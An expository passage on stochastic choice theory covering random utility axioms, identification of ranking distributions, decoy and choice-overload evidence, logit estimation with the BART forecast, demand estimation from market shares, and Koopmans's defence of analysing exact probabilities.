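2. Treat K(x,D) as the flow along the link from D to the set that remains when x leaves D. The total flow out of the full set is 1. Because the choice probabilities on each menu add up to 1, the flow into every other node equals the flow out of it.
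3. If no flow is negative, we can send one unit of probability down the network and divide it at each node in proportion to the outgoing flows. Every path then carries some probability, possibly zero. Since each path is a ranking, we have a distribution over rankings.
4. A path leads to x being chosen from D if x leaves while all of D is still there. Adding up the flows for which this is true gives back ρ(x,D).

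### McFadden and Richter's axiom

Computing the Block–Marschak sums requires the choice probabilities from every menu. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that also works when the analyst knows only some of them. Their condition starts from the choice table for each ranking, in which every entry is 0 or 1. A random utility model averages these tables, weighted by the probabilities of the rankings. In the drinks example, ρ is a third of the table for "coffee, tea, juice", plus a sixth of the table for "coffee, juice, tea", and so on.

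We can treat a table as a point in space, with one coordinate for each entry. The averages of the individual rankings' 0-or-1 tables fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with those tables as its corners. A stochastic choice function is stochastically rationalisable if it lies in this polytope.

McFadden and Richter's axiom states the same thing as a rule about sums. For any finite list of choices such as "coffee from coffee and tea", with repeats allowed, the probabilities must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ranking.

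Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, applies the axiom to a cycle. Suppose people choose coffee over tea with probability α, tea over juice with probability α, and juice over coffee with probability α. Any one ranking is consistent with at most two of these choices, because all three together form a cycle, so the axiom requires 3α ≤ 2. Applying it to the reverse cycle gives 3(1 − α) ≤ 2, so α must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the tastes in the population. Border also shows that every value in this range is possible, by writing down the six ranking probabilities that produce it.

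Random utility implies the axiom because the sum of the probabilities on the list is the average number of listed choices that the rankings make, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Stoye (2019) proves the converse in a single paragraph of *Revealed Stochastic Preference*. If ρ lies outside the polytope, a flat surface separates the two, so we can assign a weight to each entry of the table that gives ρ a higher weighted total than any corner. Adding the same constant to every weight makes them all positive, and it raises every total equally because the entries in any table add up to the number of menus. We then round the weights to fractions and multiply by a common denominator to get whole numbers. If each choice appears on a list as many times as its whole number, ρ violates the axiom on that list.

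If a person always makes the same choice from the same options, every probability is 0 or 1, and the axiom reduces to the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles in the preferences a person's choices reveal. McFadden (2006), in *Revealed stochastic preference*, describes the problem as the population analogue of the classical revealed preference problem.

The axiom covers infinitely many lists. Checking a finite number of them is enough, but Stoye warns that finding them is computationally prohibitive in general. Border suggests skipping the lists and using linear programming to test whether any set of ranking probabilities reproduces the table. That works well for a few alternatives, but with ten the program has over three million unknowns. These conditions apply to the choice probabilities, and sample frequencies can fall outside the polytope by chance even when the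 probabilities lie inside it.

### What exact probabilities leave open

When the theorems establish that some distribution over rankings produces ρ, there may be more than one. The distribution is unique with three alternatives, but Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that with four, several distributions can produce the same ρ, and two of them may have no ranking in common.

*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) illustrates this with four types of voter who face four transport policies: high-speed rail, more buses and subways, a congestion charge, and bike lanes.

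| Type | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Activists | Rail, buses, charge, lanes |
| Incrementalists | Buses, rail, lanes, charge |
| Suburban commuters | Rail, buses, lanes, charge |
| Urban commuters | Buses, rail, charge, lanes |

A hypothetical northern city is half activists and half incrementalists, and a southern one is half suburban and half urban commuters. Everyone in both cities prefers rail and buses to the other two policies. If rail and buses are both on the menu, each gets half the vote in both cities. If only one of them is, it gets every vote. If neither is, the charge and the lanes get half each. So the two cities have the same stochastic choice function, even though no voter in one has the same ranking as any voter in the other.

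The cities differ in which preferences go together. Everyone in the northern city who prefers rail to buses also prefers the charge to the lanes, while nobody in the southern city has both preferences. As with the shoppers for wine and cheese, we cannot tell from choice probabilities whether the same people make both choices. In the network, both halves of each city pass through the node where only the charge and the lanes remain, and we cannot tell from the flows which path into the node joins which path out.

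If two rankings have the same top k alternatives, in any order, exchanging their orderings of the remaining alternatives gives two new rankings. Caradonna and Turansick call this a Ryser swap. Moving equal amounts of probability from the old pair to the new pair leaves ρ unchanged, as in the change from the northern city to the southern one. Their main theorem is that any two distributions that produce the same ρ are linked by a finite sequence of such swaps. With six alternatives, more than one swap may be needed.

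The theorem lets an analyst compute the range of populations consistent with ρ. Suppose the population is 1/4 activists, 1/4 incrementalists, 3/8 suburban commuters and 1/8 urban commuters, and a planner who knows only ρ wants to know the share of suburban commuters. Replacing equal shares of suburban and urban commuters with the same shares of activists and incrementalists leaves ρ unchanged. Doing this until the urban commuters run out leaves 1/4 suburban commuters. Reversing the replacement until the activists and incrementalists run out raises the share of suburban commuters to 5/8. Any share between 1/4 and 5/8 fits the votes on every menu exactly. More votes would not narrow this range, because even exact choice probabilities do not identify the share, but asking each voter to choose from two menus would narrow it.

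ρ generally has fewer free numbers than a distribution over rankings. With four alternatives, ρ has 17 and a distribution over the 24 rankings has 23. With ten alternatives, ρ has 4,097 and the distribution has 3,628,799.

Analysts can get a unique distribution of rankings by assuming that people hold only certain rankings. For choices between gambles, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if everyone maximises expected utility, then ρ determines the distribution of tastes. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, finds that this result still holds if people may also be averse to disappointment, weighing outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value differently from better ones. Under weighted expected utility, a different generalisation, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

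Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, shows that assumptions of this kind must be very restrictive, because the fraction of all rankings that a model can admit and still be identified tends to zero as the number of alternatives grows.

Caradonna and Turansick offer another way to pick a single distribution when the alternatives have a natural order, such as cost. Their rule picks exactly one whenever random utility fits at all. In the voter example, with policies ordered by cost, it picks 5/8 suburban and 3/8 urban commuters. But the rule is a convention for choosing among distributions that fit equally well, and it would pick the same one if the city were really half activists and half incrementalists.

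### Choices from pairs

Many experiments offer only pairs. Write p(x,y) for the probability of choosing x over y. If a person ranks x above z, then wherever y falls in her ranking, she must rank x above y or y above z, or both. Random utility therefore implies the triangle inequality,

p(x,z) ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z).

Border's limits of 1/3 and 2/3 for the cycle are the triangle inequality in another form. With up to five alternatives, the triangle inequalities are all that random utility requires of choices from pairs, according to a 1980 result by Dridi that Stoye cites. With six or more alternatives there are further conditions, and *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* says that an efficient list of them is infeasible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

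Weak stochastic transitivity, another condition on pairs, looks more natural. It requires that if p(x,y) ≥ ½ and p(y,z) ≥ ½, then p(x,z) ≥ ½. In Davidson and Marschak's terms, this means that stochastic preference has no cycles. Luce's rule always satisfies it, because the alternative with the greater weight in a pair is chosen more than half the time.

Random utility does not imply that majority choices are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described the standard counterexample in the eighteenth century as a problem about voting. Suppose a third of the population ranks the drinks coffee, tea, juice, another third ranks them tea, juice, coffee, and the rest rank them juice, coffee, tea. Two-thirds then choose coffee over tea, two-thirds choose tea over juice, and two-thirds choose juice over coffee. Every person has a consistent ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle. A single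 person whose ranking varies from day to day in the same proportions would produce the same frequencies, so a cycle in her majority choices does not show that her preferences are intransitive on any one day.

Weak stochastic transitivity does not imply random utility either. Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea 90% of the time, tea over juice 90% of the time, and coffee over juice 60% of the time. These probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, since all three are above half. If her choices came from a fixed distribution over rankings, she would prefer tea to coffee and juice to tea each at most 10% of the time, so she would prefer juice to coffee at most 20% of the time. But she chooses juice over coffee 40% of the time. An experimenter who tests one condition in place of the other can therefore wrongly accept or wrongly reject the untested one.

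### Where regularity fails

Regularity is the easiest of the conditions to check, and for a long time experiments supported it. In 1963 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak found that choices among gambles satisfied it while violating Luce's rule. Luce wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. People had thought of ways it might fail, however. For example, a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu might order that dish after the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

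Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported a failure that involved no such rule. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each option had two attributes, and one option, the target, was better on one attribute while its competitor was better on the other. Some students also saw a decoy, which was worse than the target on at least one attribute and better on neither, but was better than the competitor on one. For beer, the target was 80 cents cheaper and the competitor scored 20 points higher for quality. One type of decoy scored 10 points lower than the target for quality and was no cheaper, so nobody had a reason to choose it over the target.

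The decoys took only about 2% of choices, but adding one raised the share of people who chose the option that dominated it. In the clearest case, 44% chose one of the cars without a decoy and 66% chose it with one. Under random utility, adding the decoy could not have raised that share.

The two figures in the comparison between groups come from different people. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed, so each student's choices could be compared across the two sessions. The effect was much smaller. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Leaving out cases where a student had picked the decoy, 109 choices differed between the sessions, and in 63% of these the student chose the target when the decoy was there. Huber and colleagues attribute the weaker result to students repeating their earlier choices.

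They suggest several reasons why a decoy might work. A beer of very low quality may stretch the scale, so that a gap of 20 points looks smaller. Or a person who finds it hard to trade price against quality may rely on the one easy comparison, between the target and the decoy. In both cases her ranking of the target and the competitor depends on what else is on the menu, which the random utility model excludes.

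Later researchers have found that the decoy effect depends heavily on how the options are presented. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin obtained it when numbers described the products, as in the original study, but generally not when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. In the same year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. So the effect occurs mostly when numbers describe the options, and it gives little reason to expect regularity to fail in shops.

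The other well-known failure comes from a paper by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, which Jarrett (2009) calls seminal in *Is less always more?*. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table with 6 jams, 30% bought one, against 3% of those who stopped at the table with 24. Shoppers could buy none in both cases, so adding 18 jams raised the probability of buying none from 70% to 97%.

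The two displays attracted different mixes of shoppers, since 60% of passers-by stopped at the large one and 40% at the small one. If the large display drew in people who were merely curious, then the distribution of tastes differed between the two menus, and regularity would not have to hold. But this cannot account for the whole result, because about 12% of everyone who walked past bought a jam when there were 6 and about 2% did when there were 24.

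More seriously, others have struggled to replicate the effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues tested 598 people, who chose among restaurants, charities and music downloads, and found that having more options put people off only if they had to justify their decision. The same team later pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments.

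Outside the laboratory, an apparent failure of regularity may also come from how the analyst defines the options. Demand studies usually group everything a customer might do instead of buying a listed product into one "outside option". Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, give the example of breakfast cereals, where the outside option may be pancakes in one place and omelettes in another. If a premium cereal is sold mainly in rich areas, where the alternatives to cereal also differ, an analyst comparing areas could find that an existing cereal has a larger share where the premium one is on the menu, even though every customer has a fixed ranking of the actual foods.

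Liao and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the make-up of the outside option does not vary with the menu. This condition probably held in the jam study, which alternated the displays in a single store. It often fails in market data, and their simulations show that treating the outside option as a single good can then bias the estimated utilities, sometimes enough to rank the worse of two products above the better one.

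## How economists estimate and use logit-type models

The theorems about random utility start from known choice probabilities, but Daniel McFadden had surveys in which each person reported one choice, often from options that nobody else in the survey faced at the same prices and travel times. To use such data, he replaced Luce's weights with a formula that applies to any alternative whose attributes the analyst can measure.

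### Utility from measured attributes

McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that around 1970 city planners forecast travel with gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that the number of travellers between two zones rises with the zones' size and falls with the travel time between them. Such models were of little use for predicting what would happen if a city rerouted a bus line or opened a new railway. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling each traveller's choice instead.

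Under Luce's rule the weight of the bus is a single number, and it gives no hint of what would happen if the bus became faster or dearer. McFadden wrote utility as a weighted sum of attributes. With only cost and time, the utility of option x is

V(x) = −a × cost(x) − b × time(x),

and the logit formula with λ = 1 turns these utilities into probabilities. The coefficients a and b are the same for every option, so the analyst estimates two numbers however many options there are. The same two numbers also give a utility to a railway that nobody has built yet.

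McFadden called this the conditional logit model. According to the Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of his 2000 award, other researchers had already used multinomial logit, but his derivation of it from an economic theory of choice in a population was new.

### Three commuters

To see how estimation works, take three commuters who each chose once between two options.

| Commuter | Took | Turned down |
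|---|---|---|
| Ana | Car: $8, 20 minutes | Bus: $3, 50 minutes |
| Ben | Bus: $3, 40 minutes | Train: $6, 30 minutes |
| Cleo | Carpool: $4, 30 minutes | Car: $5, 20 minutes |

Ana paid $5 to save half an hour, so if only cost and time mattered to her, her time would be worth at least $10 an hour. Ben refused to pay $3 to save ten minutes, so his is worth at most $18 an hour. Cleo refused to pay $1 to save ten minutes, so hers is worth at most $6 an hour. No single value of time fits all three choices, but a logit model can allow for this because it gives every choice some probability.

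The method of maximum likelihood picks the coefficients that make the observed choices as probable as possible. When there are two options, the logit probability of the one the person took is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the utility of the rejected option minus that of the chosen one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the likelihood:

L(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^(5a−30b)) × 1/(1 + e^(−3a+10b)) × 1/(1 + e^(−a+10b)).

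For any number of people and options, the analyst maximises the sum of the logarithms,

log L = Σ log P(n),

where P(n) is the logit probability of the option that person n took from her own menu. McFadden pointed out in his 1976 survey that for logit this function is strictly concave. It has at most one peak, so a computer that keeps moving uphill will find the right answer.

If a and b are both zero, each commuter is equally likely to take either option, and the likelihood is 1/8. The likelihood reaches its maximum of 4/27, about 0.148, when a is 0.693 per dollar and b is 0.139 per minute. The model then gives Ana's and Ben's choices a probability of 2/3 each and Cleo's a probability of 1/3. At the maximum, the expected total cost and time under the model must equal the totals in the data, which are $15 and 90 minutes for the three commuters.

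The ratio b/a is the value of travel time. One extra minute lowers utility by b, and a discount of b/a dollars offsets that loss. Here b/a is 20 cents a minute, or $12 an hour. Economists cannot estimate the scale of utility from choices, but it cancels in the ratio.

Three choices are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of a is about 1.4, twice the estimate, so the data are not enough to show that these commuters dislike paying. Economists can measure this uncertainty because conditional logit treats the choice probabilities as unknown and the choices as a sample.

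### What the functional form supplies

Each menu in the example appears only once. Ana took the car, so the observed frequency for her menu is 1, but the estimated probability is 2/3. The estimate also uses Ben's and Cleo's choices, and it assumes that a dollar matters the same amount to everyone, that a minute does too, and that the shocks to utility follow the Gumbel distribution. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and one choice from Ana's menu is too few to check it.

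When many people face the same menu, the analyst can instead calculate the sample frequency of each option, take the logarithm of the odds, and fit a straight line relating these log-odds to differences in cost and time. McFadden's survey traces this method to a 1944 paper by Joseph Berkson. It is easy to compute, but McFadden noted that many economic data sets contain no exact repetitions of a menu.

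The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* analyses a typical example, a survey of business travellers between Toronto and Montreal. The survey covers 2,779 trips, each with its own costs and times. One traveller flew for $142.80 in 56 minutes, but could have taken the train for $58.25 in 215 minutes, taken a bus for $27.52 in 301 minutes or driven for $71.63 in 262 minutes. Canada's national rail carrier commissioned the survey to learn how many people would use a high-speed train, which none of the travellers could choose.

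The conditional logit estimates imply that cutting the train's travel time by a third, or about 75 minutes, would raise its share of trips from 17% to 31%. The chapter also fits a probit model, in which the shocks are normally distributed and can be correlated across options. Its estimated effect of train time is about half as large, so the same cut would add only about 7 percentage points. Both forecasts use the same choices, so the difference comes from the assumptions about the shocks.

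### The San Francisco rail forecast

McFadden wanted to test his method on a new form of transport, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which was under construction around San Francisco when he began collecting data. According to USDOT's *Transportation and Travel Impacts of BART* (1976), it opened in stages between September 1972 and September 1974. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

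Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, describes the model and the test. The researchers estimated a logit model from 771 workers sampled before BART service was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The estimated value of time spent walking to transit was 243% of the commuter's after-tax wage, and the estimated value of time riding on transit was 91%.

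To forecast BART's share, Train had to describe three options missing from the data: reaching BART on foot, by bus and by car. He could calculate their costs and times. For features the survey did not measure, such as comfort, he assumed BART was like the bus. So he gave BART reached on foot or by bus the same constant term as a bus reached on foot, and BART reached by car the same constant term as a bus reached by car. Because the model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, he could then add these options to each person's menu without estimating anything further.

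The table compares the forecasts with what people did in the later sample. The first pair of columns includes every option, and the second pair leaves out BART reached on foot.

| Way to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without BART on foot | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
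| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden's 2002 article gives the second pair of columns, and its near-perfect forecast of 6.3% against an actual 6.2% has become well known. Officials had forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden does not mention in the article that his figures leave out an option. With every option included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3%, nearly twice the actual 6.8% and not far below the official forecast.

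Most of the error came from commuters who could walk to a station. The model predicted that 7.5% of the sample would walk to BART, but only four people (0.6%) did. After seeing the forecast fail, Train removed these four people from the sample and walking to BART from everyone's options. The 6.3% is therefore a test of the rest of the model, not a forecast of how many people would ride BART.

Train's shares imply that the later sample had about 635 people, so the 6.2% represents 39 of them. The standard error of that share is about one percentage point. The survey would also have been compatible with a true share of 5% or 7.5%, so a match to within 0.1 percentage points was partly luck.

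Train looked for reasons why the model had overpredicted transit use by 37%. IIA might have inflated the combined share of the five transit options, because they resemble one another as the red and blue buses do. He tried two models in which commuters first choose between driving alone, carpooling and transit, and then choose a type of transit. These still overpredicted transit use by 35% and 22%, so IIA was at most part of the problem. After BART opened, he estimated another model and concluded that commuters found BART reached on foot less attractive, relative to the bus, than its cost and time implied. The walking times to bus stops in the input data were also much too short, because they came from a plan for 1980 with many bus lines that did not yet exist.

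McFadden wrote that the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because his team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to transit. The test partly supports the method, since coefficients estimated from people who had never used BART predicted quite well how many would reach it by car or bus. But the model wrongly assumed that BART and the bus were alike in every way the survey had not measured, and more survey answers from before the opening could not have corrected that.

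Tests of this kind are still rare. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, found that 92% of the transport studies they examined from 2014 to 2018 reported how well the model fitted the data, but only 18.1% reported how well it predicted in a validation test. A better fit does not guarantee better predictions. Dixit, Cats and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data*, estimated models of route choice in Amsterdam before a new metro line opened and compared the predictions with later travel. A model that allowed for overlap between routes fitted the earlier data better but did not clearly predict better.

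### Nested and mixed logit in use

The two-stage models that Train tried are closely related to nested logit, which McFadden developed further in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. In that paper, households choose a community and a dwelling within it. Dwellings in the same community share features that the analyst cannot see, so each community forms a nest, and the analyst estimates how similar its dwellings are in those features.

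A city may have hundreds of thousands of dwellings, too many to include in every household's menu. McFadden proved that if the logit model holds, the analyst can estimate it from the dwelling that each household chose and a few others picked at random. This works because of IIA, the property that Debreu attacked, which implies that the odds between the sampled dwellings do not depend on the ones left out.

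Mixed logit is harder to compute because each probability is an average over all possible tastes and usually has no simple formula. The analyst instead draws many sets of tastes at random, calculates the logit probability for each, and takes the mean. But the model is very flexible, and the Nobel Prize account cites a proof by McFadden and Train that it can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. The account also lists studies by McFadden and colleagues that applied discrete choice methods to telephone service, home energy use, housing for the elderly, and Alaskans' losses from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

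### Demand from market shares

Companies and competition authorities often want to know how buyers would respond to a price rise or a merger. They rarely have a survey of individual buyers, but they may know how many units of each product sold in each market. In 1994 the economist Steven Berry showed how to estimate a logit model from such data.

Let s(x) be the share of potential buyers who bought product x, and s(0) the share who bought none of the products. If we set the utility of buying nothing to zero, then logit implies

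log s(x) − log s(0) = q(x) − a × price(x) + ξ(x).

Here q(x) is the value of the product's measured characteristics, such as a car's size and horsepower, and ξ(x) is the value of everything the analyst cannot measure, such as style or reputation. If 30% of households buy a certain coffee and 60% buy none, the left-hand side is log(0.30/0.60), or −0.69. This is Berkson's method, with market shares in place of frequencies from repeated choices.

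The model needs the term ξ because the shares are so precise. If a product has a 1% share among ten million potential buyers who choose independently, the standard error of that share is about 0.003 percentage points. A formula with a few coefficients for price and measured characteristics will miss most shares by much more than that, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Berry attributed the whole gap to ξ, the product's unmeasured quality.

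A company that sells an attractive product can charge more for it. Price then rises with ξ, and a straight-line fit makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Analysts deal with this by using variables that affect the price but not buyers' tastes, such as the cost of materials.

In 1995 Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes extended the method to mixed logit and applied it to twenty years of American car sales. Under plain logit, IIA implies that if the price of a luxury car rises, many of its former buyers switch to cheap small cars. When tastes vary, most of them switch to other expensive cars. Mixed logit has no simple formula for the left-hand side, so the computer finds the utilities step by step for each trial distribution of tastes. It starts from a guess, calculates the predicted shares, raises the utility of each car whose predicted share is too low, lowers it where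 the share is too high, and repeats until the predicted shares equal the observed ones.

Both methods rest on the exact-frequency assumption, that the analyst knows the choice probabilities and not only sample frequencies. In McFadden's surveys, each commuter's choice is a random draw with unknown probabilities. Berry's equation uses the observed share as the probability, and ξ is calculated as if that share had no error. This is a good approximation for national car sales, but it requires enough buyers for each product. In 2004, Berry, Oliver Linton and Pakes showed that the usual statistical theory for the method holds only if the number of consumers grows fast enough relative to the number of products.

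Some measurement error remains in the shares however many cars are sold, because the analyst has to decide who counts as a potential buyer. Counting ten million people instead of twenty million doubles every product's share.

### Products that nobody bought

The approximation fails in small markets. Supermarket data often record sales by store and week, and a store may stock hundreds of products in a category. If 500 shoppers each buy a given product with probability 0.002, the expected number of sales is one, and there is a 37% chance that nobody buys it. If nobody does, the observed share is zero, and Berry's equation has no solution for that product because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

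Logit with finite utilities gives every product a positive probability, so under the model a zero share can only come from sampling. McFadden's log-likelihood can still be computed, because a product that nobody chose adds no term of its own to the sum. A zero share is a problem only if the analyst treats it as the probability.

The simplest remedy is to drop the products with no sales, but this biases the results. Suppose that a price rise cuts a product's expected weekly sales in a store from 2 to 0.5, a fall of 75%, and that sales follow the Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events. The product sells nothing in 14% of weeks at the low price and 61% at the high price. Without these weeks, average sales are 2.31 at the low price and 1.27 at the high price. This is a fall of only 45%, so buyers seem much less sensitive to price than they are.

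Another common remedy is to replace each zero by a small number. The number is arbitrary, and using one sale instead of a thousandth of a sale raises the left-hand side of Berry's equation by 6.9, which is more than the difference between the logs of a 50% share and a 0.1% share. Analysts can also combine stores or weeks until the zeros disappear, but then they lose price changes they could have learned from.

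Amit Gandhi, Zhentong Lu and Xiaoxia Shi (2023) drop the assumption that shares are exact. They assume that each product's expected sales are above some minimum, and use this to construct upper and lower bounds on the utility that the equation would have given if the probability were known. They estimate the coefficients from these bounds. In simulations the method worked even when 95% of the shares were zero. On supermarket data, it gave an estimate of buyers' price sensitivity about twice as high as the usual methods did.

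Jean-Pierre Dubé, Ali Hortaçsu and Joonhwi Joo (2021) instead allow the probability of buying a product to be exactly zero, because shoppers may not consider some products at all, and they correct for how products drop out. It is hard to tell from sales data alone whether nobody considers a product or people buy it very rarely. McFadden raised this difficulty about positivity in the 1970s.

### Logit against machine learning

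Logit and its extensions are still the standard way to predict travel choices, but machine-learning models now predict them more accurately. In *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare logit with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and Mitra, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data so that they can make predictions from a new table with little further work. The comparison uses 10,719 answers to hypothetical questions about travel in Switzerland, including a proposed high-speed line called Swissmetro, and records of real trips in London.

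For the Swiss data, logit predicted 63.7% of the choices correctly, and the foundation models predicted 77.7% and 78.0%. For the London data, logit predicted 69.8% correctly and the foundation models just over 74%. If choice is random, we should not expect any model to reach 100%. Someone who knew the exact probabilities in the three-commuter example would still be wrong a third of the time.

Part of the Swiss gap may come from how the data were collected. Each respondent answered nine questions, and Wang and colleagues do not report keeping each respondent's answers together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If some were split up, a flexible model could use a person's training answers to predict her test answers, which it could not do for a new traveller.

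Accuracy is also a poor guide to how people would respond to a change in price. Wang and colleagues raised the cost of one option slightly for each traveller and checked whether its predicted probability fell. It always fell with logit, but with Mitra it fell for 90.3% of the Swiss observations and only 50.8% of those in London. Wang and colleagues suggest that expensive trips are common among wealthy travellers with strong habits, so the model associates a high cost with a high probability of choosing the option. A planner who used Mitra to set fares could conclude that raising them attracts passengers.

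For the Swiss travellers, Mitra's median value of time was 0.30 francs an hour and logit's estimate was 79.7 francs. Published estimates range from 50 to 100 francs. In London, logit's value of time on public transport was £1.76 an hour, below the published range of £5 to £20 for commuters. Mitra's median of £7.47 was inside that range, although 40% of its individual estimates were negative.

To combine the strengths of the two approaches, Wang and colleagues first estimate an ordinary logit model and fix its coefficients for time and cost. They then add a correction to each option's utility, calculated from the foundation model's predictions for that traveller. This raised accuracy to 76.6% for the Swiss data and about 72% for London. Higher costs always reduced the predicted probability, because the correction does not change with price and the response to a price change comes entirely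 from the logit coefficients. Testing whether that response is the right size would need data from before and after a real change, like those Train had for BART.

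## The case for treating exact choice frequencies as data

Berry's equation treats observed market shares as exact because this makes estimation easier, but the shortcut fails when few people buy each product. Theorists who assume that the analyst knows ρ exactly usually want instead to learn what choices could reveal if data were unlimited, and they leave sampling error for a later stage. Strzalecki remarks in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that econometricians also routinely start from limiting frequencies.

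### What no sample can settle

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the standard defence of this practice. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined an analyst who records the price of a good and the quantity sold over many periods. Each record is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift at random from one period to the next. Suppose that demand is q = 10 − p + u and supply is q = 2 + p + v, where u and v are the shifts. A prankster adds two-thirds of the first equation to a third of the second and announces that the result is the demand line:

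q = 7⅓ − ⅓p + (2u + v)/3.

The line slopes downwards, as a demand line should, and fits every recorded price and quantity exactly. But it makes buyers look only a third as responsive to price as they are. Recording more periods will not reveal the error, because the false equation follows from the true ones.

Recording another variable might help the analyst identify the demand line. If the good is a crop, rainfall may affect supply but not demand. Any mixture of the demand and supply equations then includes rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation. With enough observations, the analyst can find the true demand line, provided that rainfall does affect supply.

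Koopmans separated identification from statistical inference by supposing that the analyst knows the probability distribution of the observations. He described such knowledge as a limit "approachable but not attainable" by observation. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, argued that identification logically precedes estimation and testing, because we can learn from a sample only about the distribution it comes from. If two explanations imply the same distribution, no sample can distinguish them. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, described identification as concerning what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample, and statistical inference as concerning what she can conclude from a finite one.

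For example, the northern and southern cities have the same ρ, so no number of votes can distinguish them. Caradonna and Turansick obtain similar results for models of bounded rationality and of choice over time.

This kind of analysis also shows which records are worth collecting. Suppose a café offers coffee and tea on half of its days and adds juice on the other half, with the same number of customers each day. It knows only its total sales, which are 50% coffee, 30% tea and 20% juice. Juice must therefore take 40% of sales on the days it is available. With these totals, coffee's share could have fallen from 60% to 40% when juice was added, as random utility allows, or risen from 40% to 60%, which would violate regularity.

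The café's records show how often each menu and each choice occurred, but not which choices came from which menu. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025) prove in *Marginal stochastic choice* that such records can never refute random utility. Luce's rule also fits essentially any such records, although the analyst can often recover its weights. In the café, Luce's rule implies that coffee's share is 62.5% without juice and 37.5% with it. These exact shares depend on assuming the rule, and the analyst cannot tell from the sales totals whether it is true.

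### Identified but not learned

The argument is much stronger for negative results than for positive ones. If exact probabilities cannot settle a question, no sample can. But even when exact probabilities do determine a quantity, estimating it may take an impractically large sample. In the running example, ρ implies that 1/15 of people rank juice first, tea second and coffee last. The analyst finds this share by taking the difference between tea's probabilities on two menus. With 20 independent choices from each menu, the standard error of the difference is 0.15, more than twice the share itself, and her estimate will be negative about a quarter of the time. She would need over 10,000 choices from each menu to cut the standard error to a tenth of the share.

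Theorists may also be tempted to add assumptions until the parameters they care about are identified. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against this and said a model should come from prior knowledge of the subject. The temptation arises in stochastic choice because a random utility model with many alternatives can be identified only if it excludes almost all rankings.

Using data also does not require identification. In the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald published in 1950, a decision-maker picks a rule that assigns an action to each possible sample. She judges the rule by its average performance over the samples she might draw, and the rule need not estimate anything. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that identification is still useful to her. Someone who knows the distribution can do at least as well as someone who has only a sample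 from it, so identification gives an upper bound on how well she can do with any sample. This bound is often easier to calculate than a rule's performance in finite samples.

When exact knowledge leaves more than one possibility open, Manski's ceiling requires that the person with that knowledge can randomise. Suppose a planner must choose between two policies, one right for the northern city and the other for the southern, and a wrong choice means a loss of 1. She knows ρ exactly but not which city she is in. Whichever policy she commits to, she may lose 1. If she tosses a coin, her expected loss is ½ in either city. A planner with a finite sample could use an uninformative feature of it as her coin, and so do better in the worst case than someone with exact knowledge who must commit to one policy.

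### Deterministic theory idealises as well

Defenders can also reply that the older theory makes at least as bold an assumption, since nobody can observe its choice correspondence, the full list of options a person would accept from each menu. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that students regularly ask how anyone could observe such a list, and that many textbooks either avoid the question or assume that a person would accept only one option from each menu. That assumption rules out indifference, and therefore the standard model of the consumer.

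Some experimenters have tried to observe every option a subject is willing to choose. In a design by Bouacida, subjects may choose several options, earn a small bonus for doing so, and then receive one of their choices at random. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that such methods work only in specially designed experiments and may introduce complications. For instance, a subject might add an option she likes slightly less to collect the bonus.

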